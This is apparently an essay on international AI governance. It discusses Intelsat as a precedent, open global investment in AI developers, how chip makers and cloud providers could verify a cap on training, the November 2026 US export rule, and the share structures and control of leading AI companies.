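In 1962 Congress created a private company called COMSAT to work with other countries on a satellite system. Half its shares went to telephone and telegraph companies and half to the public, and the president appointed 3 of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

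Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. But major decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so the United States had to win over at least some European countries. If 60 days passed without agreement, another 8.5 percent was enough for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States accepted that it would lose influence later, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40 percent.

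Those permanent agreements are especially relevant to who should take part in an AI agreement. Governments signed a treaty, and each then either signed a second, operating agreement itself or chose a public or private telecommunications body to sign it. COMSAT, a private company, signed for the United States. The governments met in an assembly where each had one vote, while the signatories of the operating agreement voted according to their investment.

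Under the United Nations' text of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, the treaty could take effect only after two thirds of the original member states had joined. Those states had to account for two thirds of the investment, and they or their telecommunications bodies had to have signed the operating agreement. A similar treaty and operating agreement could give AI companies obligations and votes on technical matters without making them parties to the treaty.

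Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after it began, but its members still built alternatives. France and Germany, both members, developed a satellite called Symphonie and needed an American rocket to launch it in 1974. The United States agreed on condition that they did not use the satellite commercially. Co-owning Intelsat had not made the Europeans comfortable with depending on American rockets, and by 1979 they had their own, Ariane.

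Intelsat's members also received more than AGI Corp's shareholders would. Besides a return on their money, they got the satellite service and free access to inventions and technical data. The U.S. government would be very reluctant to share technical data on frontier AI. Forethought accepts that AGI would have greater military uses than satellites did, and suggests limiting full technical access to a few close allies. That would make the project easier to set up, but it would leave out China, whose cooperation matters most.

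MacAskill has since gone further, proposing in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* a project based largely on Intelsat that would have a monopoly on developing AGI and help prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Bostrom thinks governments would take too long to create such a body and would have to pay for it themselves, whereas private investors already pay for AGI Corp's real counterparts.

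When Intelsat became a private company in 2001, its member states kept a small treaty organisation, now called ITSO, to supervise it. According to ITSO (2025), it has 149 member states and makes sure the company meets its public service obligations. When the satellite operator SES bought Intelsat in July 2025, the supervision extended to SES. So a large group of states can supervise a private company without owning it, although it is much easier to check whether a company sells satellite capacity to poor countries than whether it develops AI safely.

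### A promise to share extreme profits

A company could also share its profits with people who own no shares. In 2020 researchers connected with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise that a developer makes before anyone knows who will succeed. The developer would give away part of any profits above a threshold such as 1 percent of the world's economic output, which is currently more than $1 trillion a year and several times the largest annual profit any company has made.

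The promise costs a company almost nothing when it signs, so companies should be more willing to sign. It would also reach people left out of open investment. But it gives them no votes, and a rival government would probably not slow its own project in return for a donation that may never come. A developer could also try to renegotiate as it neared the threshold.

OpenAI has already done something like this. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with the rest going to its non-profit parent. It removed the caps when it reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26 percent of the company instead. That stake may turn out to be very valuable, but the change shows that it is risky to rely on a company's own promise when it needs new investors.

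Some people object to how much founders and early investors would keep under open investment. The computer scientist Wei Dai says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he did not want to add to the risk of extinction. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, he argues that open investment rewards people for having made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that it would be wrong to confiscate money that people made under the existing rules, but that governments could tax it more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax on personal gains above $1 trillion.

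### Who is allowed to buy, and who has bought

Under current U.S. law, the government can decide which foreigners may own an important technology company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases and can recommend that the president block them. As Bostrom notes, it can also approve a purchase on condition that the buyer accepts limits on its stake, voting rights or access to information.

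In 2018 Congress let the committee review even small stakes in companies with critical technology, if the investor would get a board seat, non-public technical information or a part in important decisions. A fund that buys a few listed shares and takes no part in running the company is usually unaffected. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up approvals for investors from allied countries and to keep money linked to China out of sensitive fields, including AI. Foreigners can therefore share in a company's profits much more easily than they can gain influence over it, and the rules are strictest for China, the country Bostrom most wants to include.

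Approval may not last, either. In 2020 the Chinese company Kunlun had to sell the dating app Grindr, years after buying it, because the committee worried about what China could do with its users' data.

China is no more open to foreign shareholders, since its government restricts foreign ownership in many technology businesses and its courts give investors weaker protection. Commenters raised this as an objection to the model. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* summarises Bostrom's answer that the objection affects how likely the model is to be adopted, not whether it is desirable. That is logically right, but he recommends the model largely because it is realistic, so the objection still weakens his case.

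Foreign states have nevertheless bought a good deal:

- MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024 and helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026.
- GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, was one of the two main leaders of the same Anthropic round.
- Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in both Anthropic and xAI.
- SoftBank, a private Japanese company, owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025.

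In 2024 Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for a block of its shares, on national security grounds. In July 2025 its chief executive, Amodei, told staff in a leaked memo that the company would seek Gulf money after all, and that this would probably enrich dictators. He apparently saw no other way to keep up with competitors.

So shareholding works reasonably well for rich, friendly states. However, none of these investors was a serious rival of the United States, and no large Chinese state fund appears among the known major investors in OpenAI or Anthropic. Gulf governments have also wanted more than financial returns. The United Arab Emirates trains its own models, and in May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build one of the world's largest AI data centre sites in Abu Dhabi. Emirati leaders seem to want shares in addition to AI at home rather than instead of it.

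### Whether foreign owners could trust the law

Bostrom argues that American property law protects foreigners better than American treaties do. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt promised Churchill that the two countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that cooperation, and Britain built its own bomb at great expense. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides even a treaty that the Senate has approved. But Bostrom points out that the constitutional right to compensation for seized property also covers foreign shareholders, who can sue to enforce it.

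A government can make shares useless without taking them, though. Under American sanctions law, the president can freeze a foreigner's assets during a declared emergency, so that the owner still owns them but can't sell them or collect the income. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that the government owed nothing to a Cypriot businessman whose options on American shares had expired while sanctions on Libya stopped him from exercising them.

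In the largest recent example, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Any Chinese official considering buying a fifth of AGI Corp would remember that. A freeze on China's shares would be most likely during a war over Taiwan, which is also when China would most want influence over American AI.

Bostrom acknowledges such freezes and says that courts often review them or that owners are compensated later. He also thinks the strong demand for U.S. government bonds shows that investors still trust the United States. But China, the investor whose trust the model most depends on, has reduced its reported holdings from about $1.3 trillion in 2013 to less than $700 billion in late 2025. Some of the money may have moved to accounts in other countries, so the actual drop may be smaller.

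Compensation may also be the wrong remedy. Bostrom mentions the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States guaranteed to the Sioux by treaty in 1868 and took after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, but they have refused the money ever since because they want the land. A state that lost its place in the most powerful AI project might likewise not accept money as a substitute.

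### Security and speed

A share of the profits is of little use to a government that fears for its survival. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed, though the paper calls this speculative. If that happened, foreign shareholders would depend on the project's controllers continuing to respect their property rights.

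In response, Bostrom proposes adding other agreements, such as arms control treaties and promises of non-aggression. That is sensible, but governments would still have to negotiate those agreements, which are the difficult part. Shares might make the negotiations friendlier. They could also give a foreign fund access to a listed company's public accounts and shareholder meetings. The fund could then learn more than most governments now know about a rival's AI project, but not what was happening inside the laboratory.

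Foreign money may also speed up AI development. When MGX or GIC puts billions into a developer, the developer buys more chips. One commenter on Bostrom's paper suggests that states buy only existing shares from other investors, so that none of the money reaches the company. This would help, although heavy buying would still push up the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later.

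The more serious problem is that owning shares changes a government's own interests. Suppose Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Norway owned large stakes in American developers and then joined talks on a limit to training. Each would be negotiating over the value of its own savings. They might support safety tests that kept out smaller competitors, but a long pause could cost them billions. Bostrom accepts that anyone who wants a pause needs a different proposal, according to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*. Whether companies with shareholders could slow down is a separate question of law and competition.

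Some shareholders would have good reasons to support limits. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so an AI disaster that damaged the wider economy could easily cost it more than its AI shares had earned. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company doesn't have that broad exposure. If states own parts of frontier developers, broad funds like Norway's would probably make better partners in a safety agreement than funds that have bet heavily on one company.

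## Whether chip makers and cloud providers would enforce an agreement or resist it

Under all four views, someone has to check what developers do. Sales records from chip makers and usage records from cloud providers could make a limit on training fairly easy to verify, but the limit would cut into these companies' sales. The companies might help enforce an agreement, lobby to weaken it, or do both.

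### From ASML's machines to the data centre

Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes them. TSMC uses them to manufacture processors that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. Memory companies supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Other firms test the chips and build them into servers, which cloud providers and developers install in data centres.

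Very few companies can do these jobs. According to If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips. Probably only two or three factories can run the manufacturing process used for most of these chips.

| Link | Main companies | Whose law reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | The Netherlands |
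| Manufacture of processors | TSMC; SMIC for Huawei's chips | Taiwan; China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; the United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and Google; Huawei | The United States; China |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle; Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance | The country where the building stands, and the company's home country |

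American law reaches further than the table suggests, because the United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a change from November that may require a factory anywhere in the world to get an American licence before transferring an advanced chip if Washington has not approved or authorised the chip's designer. Designers in Israel cannot get the easier of the two statuses, so the US government can hold up a sale between a Taiwanese factory and an Israeli company. It has much less power over Huawei, whose chips a Chinese factory makes for Chinese customers.

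Belfield compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of governments that coordinate their export rules for nuclear equipment, keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Belfield and his co-authors also estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so there are few to track.

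So inspectors would have fewer factories to visit than nuclear inspectors do. But concentration also gives each company more power to block an agreement in practice. If one of 59 valve makers refused to keep records, governments could stop buying its valves with little disruption. Nobody can replace ASML or TSMC within a few years, and a government that threatened to shut either of them down would put its own economy at risk.

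### Following a chip

Belfield proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer until someone destroys the chip. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so every seller would have a reason to verify the buyer's identity.

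Inspectors would only need to check a sample. Suppose a company had secretly moved 5 percent of its chips and an inspector asked to see 100 at random. The chance that all 100 would be in place is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Someone who diverts enough chips to train a frontier model is therefore quite likely to get caught, as long as the chips were in the registry. None of the six companies is Chinese, so Huawei's chips would not be covered unless China ran a similar registry and let others audit it.

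A chip could also help to confirm its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. Moving a chip from Europe to China would add something like 80 milliseconds to the round trip, which is much easier to notice than the few microseconds Belfield gives.

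Location checks would catch a smuggler who ships chips to Shenzhen, but not a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be where they are supposed to be.

Belfield also describes chips that could enforce rules directly. A chip might block connection to a large cluster, slow down unless it keeps receiving a signed permit, or start a big training run only after several governments have approved it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing designs that can withstand tampering by a skilled state would take two to five years, and they had seen little progress in the year after it came out. They think owners could adapt existing chips in another year or two, provided someone had already tracked them. A treaty signed next year would therefore have to rely on paperwork and inspectors.

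Chip makers could help sooner by reporting large orders. A company that wants to train a frontier model needs many thousands of chips and usually has to order them months ahead. Under the MIRI draft, governments would give the technical body 14 days' notice before any AI chips changed hands or moved, and would update their registers of larger clusters every 90 days.

### What a cloud provider can see

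*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud providers to banks and airlines, which already check identities, keep records and turn customers away on a government's behalf. A cloud provider could do the same for AI and also guard its customers' models against theft.

Cloud providers' billing records already contain much of the necessary information. A provider can estimate the size of a customer's training run by multiplying the number of chips used by their speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. At half that speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the MIRI draft starts to require approval. They take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it bans training. Scher and colleagues would therefore let people keep up to 16 H100s,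 which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably also tell whether a customer was training a large model or running an existing one, since the two use the hardware differently. The provider would have to look at the customer's code and data to learn which data went into the model or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. Cutting off a customer's account is easy, but blocking one dangerous model among many on the same account would take new technology.

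Renting out computing power gives a government finer control than selling chips, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules the same day, while a seller can't take its chips back. Microsoft did something similar in September 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The case suggests that providers can act on misuse but may not detect it themselves, since the newspaper found the problem first.

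A developer could also split its work among several providers so that no single one saw a large training run. To detect this, providers would have to report in the same format to a body that could add up the totals. Companies that train models in their own data centres pose a worse problem. Google Cloud would be reporting on Google, and Microsoft would be reporting on OpenAI, of which it owns about a quarter. Heim and colleagues rightly want the same duties to cover a company's internal use, but an outsider would still have to check those reports.

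The United States came close to creating some of these duties. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a very capable model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The rule would have missed most frontier training because it covered only foreign customers, and American developers do most of that training. Heim and colleagues had recommended extending the rule to American developers.

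Customer checks returned in November 2026 as part of export law. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), companies that export AI chips now have to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. These checks establish a customer's nationality but not what the customer is training.

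### Two agreements built on chips

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would not sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that failed to meet the standards of an international AI agency. This rule is based on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or the equipment for processing it to states without IAEA safeguards.

The agreement would grow out of today's export controls in four phases. Governments would start with the registry, then audit the chain of holders, then require security features on new chips. In the last phase, they would withhold chips from states outside the agreement. Belfield thinks the agreement could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state that stockpiled chips before breaking the rules would not stay competitive for long, since chips go out of date within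 a few years.

He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic production, and that it would divide the world into states allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. He also expects it to anger China, but replies that existing controls already cut China off, while his agreement would offer a way to regain access. That was a reasonable answer in September 2024, but the United States has since offered China some fairly advanced chips and China has blocked them at customs. This suggests that access to American chips may be a weaker inducement than he hoped.

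The MIRI draft's chip-monitoring article would include China from the start and go further. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. They would also monitor memory production. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Parties could trade chips with each other fairly freely, because the technical body would normally approve the sales. Sales of manufacturing equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that the rule for equipment is stricter because a chip is useful for a few years, but a country that joined, built its own factories and then withdrew could make chips for many years. States outside the treaty could buy neither chips nor equipment, though they might still rent monitored chips in member states.

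Chip production could continue under the article, so it would be less drastic for Nvidia than it sounds. ASML would fare worse, since either government could veto sales of its machines. The explanatory notes mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proved impossible. Chip makers would therefore have a strong interest in making the monitoring work, at least once they believed governments were serious.

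### What they have to lose

Nvidia can easily afford to register its chips. In the three months to 25 October 2026, it made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, or about 93 percent, came from data centres. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, so even $100 a chip for registration and audits would have added about a third of a percent to the price.

A cap on training, by contrast, could remove a large share of Nvidia's revenue. The same chips train and run models, and Nvidia does not regularly publish how its sales divide between the two. It estimated in early 2024 that running models accounted for about 40 percent of its data-centre revenue, but that share has probably changed since. If training now accounts for half, a cap that eliminated this demand would cost Nvidia about $54 billion a quarter. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest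 Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion in the quarter to July, about 8 percent of revenue. Nvidia has lobbied hard over the Chinese market, so it would presumably lobby harder over a loss nearly seven times as large.

Some of that loss might never happen. If developers could no longer train bigger models, they might spend the money on running existing ones for longer on each question, and businesses might find more uses for them. But some demand for running models comes from people switching to new ones, and a cap would slow that switching.

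Nvidia has also committed to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity from its suppliers, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The increase came mainly from multi-year contracts for memory. Nvidia expects to pay $203 billion of the total in its next financial year. If governments capped training in the meantime, Nvidia would have to either pay for memory it couldn't sell or persuade its suppliers to share the loss. That would give SK Hynix and Samsung, and so the South Korean government, a reason to oppose the cap too.

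The largest cloud providers are Nvidia's main customers. They and other similarly large companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in one quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count made after their first-quarter results. Much of that money goes into buildings and chips that earn revenue only if someone uses them.

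Contracts and shareholdings tie cloud providers and chip makers closely to developers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which would then spend heavily on Nvidia's systems. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of its shares for almost nothing, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI installs. A supplier that reported a violation by one of these developers might hurt its biggest customer and its own investment.

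The effects would depend heavily on the kind of agreement, as these rough estimates show:

| Company | Incident reporting | Chip tracking | A cap on training that leaves use of existing models free |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Almost no effect | Almost no effect on its costs; some sales might need more governments' approval | Fewer orders after a few years, if chip makers build fewer factories |
| TSMC and the memory makers | Almost no effect | More records and inspections | Lower sales, with expensive factories partly idle |
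| Nvidia and AMD | Little effect, unless an incident involves a flaw in their chips | A small cost per chip and the loss of sales that end in smuggling; possibly more legal exports, if governments trust the tracking | Loss of much of the demand for training; continued sales for running models |
| Huawei | Little effect | Loss of secrecy about how many chips it can make | Lower sales for training, though Chinese customers would still want its chips to run models |
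| Cloud providers | Some embarrassment and legal risk when an incident happens on their systems | Administrative work that large providers can manage more easily than small ones | Loss of training contracts, spare capacity, and uncertain effects on their stakes in developers |

Most of these companies could accept incident reporting and tracking, and the largest might benefit, because smaller competitors would find the paperwork harder. But they have good reason to resist the cap. Cloud providers are probably a little more flexible than Nvidia, since they can rent idle chips to hospitals or banks, while Nvidia depends on selling new ones.

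### Nvidia's lobbying on China and location checks

Nvidia has spent much of the past two years trying to sell more chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier export rules. It reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Observer reports that by December Huang's lobbying had helped Nvidia regain access to the Chinese market.

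That month Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to Chinese buyers if the US government received 25 percent, as Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* recalls. The payment gave the government a direct interest in the sales it was supposed to control. So far it has probably collected little. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). (Customers with headquarters in China can still buy other products, or use them elsewhere, which may explain the 8 percent.)

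Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero, and he has argued that export controls mainly help Huawei. The argument serves Nvidia's interests, but it matters for verification because an American registry would not cover the Huawei chips that had replaced Nvidia's.

Smuggling makes the zero figure doubtful anyway. Voice of America cites a Reuters analysis of more than 150 Chinese documents, which found projects that relied on restricted Nvidia processors. The projects were worth over $3 billion, including buildings and power supplies as well as chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered smuggling fairly small. A year later, Scher and colleagues estimated that there were at least 100,000 H100s in China, which is harder to call small.

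Nvidia resisted proposals to build location checks into its chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on exported AI chips. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. A few days later, the company published a blog post denying that its chips had back doors or kill switches and arguing that they never should. Its concern had some merit, because Chinese customers had reason to avoid a chip that the US government could switch off, and hackers might learn to use the same mechanism.

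By December, Reuters was reporting that Nvidia had developed software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies, much as Belfield describes. This largely refutes the claim that location checks can't be done, but customers could choose whether to install the software, and a smuggler would leave it out. Nvidia seems much more willing to offer verification as a product than to accept it as a condition of sale.

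### How the other suppliers have behaved

ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed one. The company has complained about American pressure and kept selling China older machines, which brought in more than a third of its revenue in 2024. But it has obeyed the rule, even though doing so costs it money. It had little choice, because the machines are too large to smuggle and nobody can keep one running without ASML's engineers.

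Even a careful chip maker can fail to notice that its chips are reaching a banned customer. In October 2024, TSMC told the US government that a chip it had made had turned up in a Huawei AI processor, despite the ban on supplying Huawei. An outside research firm had found the chip when it examined the processor. TSMC had made the chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, and apparently had not known who would end up with it. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied working with Huawei.

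Nvidia faces similar questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed over possible smuggling, according to Observer, which adds that nobody has accused Nvidia of wrongdoing. Observer also reports that in 1987, after a Toshiba subsidiary had sold high-tech equipment to the Soviet Union, the US Senate voted to keep Toshiba's products out of the country for at least two years, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours. A chip maker would probably check its customers more thoroughly if it feared losing a major market than if it expected a fine.

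Cloud providers have fought limits on where they can build. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, would have required licences to export advanced chips almost everywhere. It also offered trusted cloud companies a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. In return, they would have had to report to the government and keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Nvidia and Oracle publicly attacked the rule, and Microsoft asked the Trump administration to relax it.

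The companies had Chinese customers to protect. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was among the largest customers of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He added that Malaysia had been building about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Serving these customers was legal at the time because American rules covered chip sales but generally not the rental of computing power.

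### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on the 19th. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train models for such companies, and subsidiaries of parent companies in those countries. It can apply to chips already in place if the data centre later starts serving a restricted customer.

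The limit corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 750 H100s would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule should stop a Chinese company from renting enough computing power in one place for a frontier model. But the same chips would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days. To enforce that cap, governments would need a far lower limit that applied to every customer regardless of nationality.

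The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month. Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia by filing reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. The exemption applies to the five-country requirement, so an American company that rented a lot of computing power to ByteDance from Malaysia would apparently still come under the worldwide control.

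The exemption makes the rule much easier for the big American cloud providers to accept, because they lose some Chinese customers but gain an advantage over local rivals. The rule is harder on Nvidia, though it can probably find other buyers for most of the chips that Chinese companies would have rented. So we could infer fairly little from these companies' compliance about how they would respond to a rule that reduced their total sales. The monthly reports could still be useful later as a starting point for an international registry.

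The rule also depends on an uncertain legal claim. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US export control bureau had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A data-centre company that lost a large Chinese contract might have a decent case in court.

The rule would also not work in its current form as part of an agreement with China. The Chinese government objected to it and has no reason to see it as neutral verification. Chinese officials would want the same records about OpenAI's training runs in Texas that the US government wants about ByteDance's in Malaysia. American cloud providers have never had to give such records to a foreign government, and many of their customers would dislike their doing so.

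### What would settle the question

Two deadlines in early 2027 should produce some evidence. Companies have until 19 January to comment on the November rule. If Nvidia and the cloud providers object to losing sales but accept the record keeping, that would support the idea that they could help with verification. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers have until mid-February, 90 days after the rule's start, to get a licence. How many cut customers off and how many reorganise their contracts to stay below the limit will also be evidence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will decide on licences case by case, so the government could also weaken the rule by approving most applications.

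A trial would be more informative. A safety institute could ask several cloud providers to report every training run above an agreed size, and arrange for a few developers to hide test runs among their ordinary work. The number of hidden runs the providers found would show how well they can detect training. A second trial could cover companies that use their own data centres, with auditors checking the companies' reports against electricity use and chip registers. Neither trial would require a treaty, and both would cost little compared with what these companies spend in a week.

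Governments should also ask Nvidia and the cloud providers how much of their revenue comes from training. Without that number, it is hard to say whether a cap would cost them a tenth of their sales or more than half, or what it would take to compensate them.

It will be harder to find out how suppliers would act under a cap on total demand, because no government has yet asked them to accept one. Their past conduct mostly concerns sales to China, which American suppliers could usually replace with sales to other buyers. A large supplier publicly supporting a limit on its best American customers would be stronger evidence that suppliers would accept a cap. In China, the equivalent would be Beijing letting foreign inspectors see how many AI chips Huawei makes and who receives them.

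## Whether companies with shareholders can agree to slow down

A cap on training would reduce chip makers' sales, but it would keep developers from building the better models that their investors are paying for. Even so, shareholders in the leading American developers mostly lack the votes to stop a slowdown, and the law lets directors give up some profit for safety. Rivals who keep training are a bigger obstacle than shareholders. The obvious remedy is to agree with them on a slower pace, but competition law may forbid it.

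### Who profits and who votes

Most leading developers have separated rights to profits from voting rights, much as Bostrom's AGI Corp would, so the people who would lose the most money from a slowdown often could not prevent one.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its value at the offer price of $83 a share at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before listing, sets out five classes of share. The public buys class A shares, which have one vote each. Amazon and Google hold class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no vote.

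Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values the stakes at more than $300 billion at the offer price. Neither Amazon nor Google can vote for Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. They decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders on those matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class T share and elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they would lose no money if a slowdown halved the share price.

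The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than an AI safety regulator. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

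The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 246 million for each of them, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although the figures include some options and proxies. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge weakens their personal interest in the share price but doesn't remove it, since they would presumably rather give away $16 billion than $8 billion.

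The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company and appoints its directors. Just after the reorganisation of October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, so the new investors received about a seventh of the company. If Microsoft bought nothing in that round, its stake fell to about 23 percent.

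OpenAI sent regulators a confidential draft of its own listing documents in June. In September Altman said the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By November its president, Greg Brockman, was signalling that it could be ready in 2027 (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). Outsiders will not know the exact current stakes until OpenAI publishes those documents.

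| Developer | Main claims on profit | Who has control | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and the founders, with very roughly an eighth to a seventh each; funds, employees and the public | The founders, with 50.1 percent of most votes; the Trust, which elects four of seven directors | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft and the Foundation, probably with a little under a quarter each; SoftBank, Nvidia, Amazon, funds and employees | The Foundation | Draft filing in June 2026; perhaps a listing in 2027 |
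| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet | Its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | Since 2004 |
| Meta | Its own shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 percent of the votes | Since 2012 |
| xAI | Shareholders of its parent, SpaceX | Elon Musk | SpaceX, since June 2026 |

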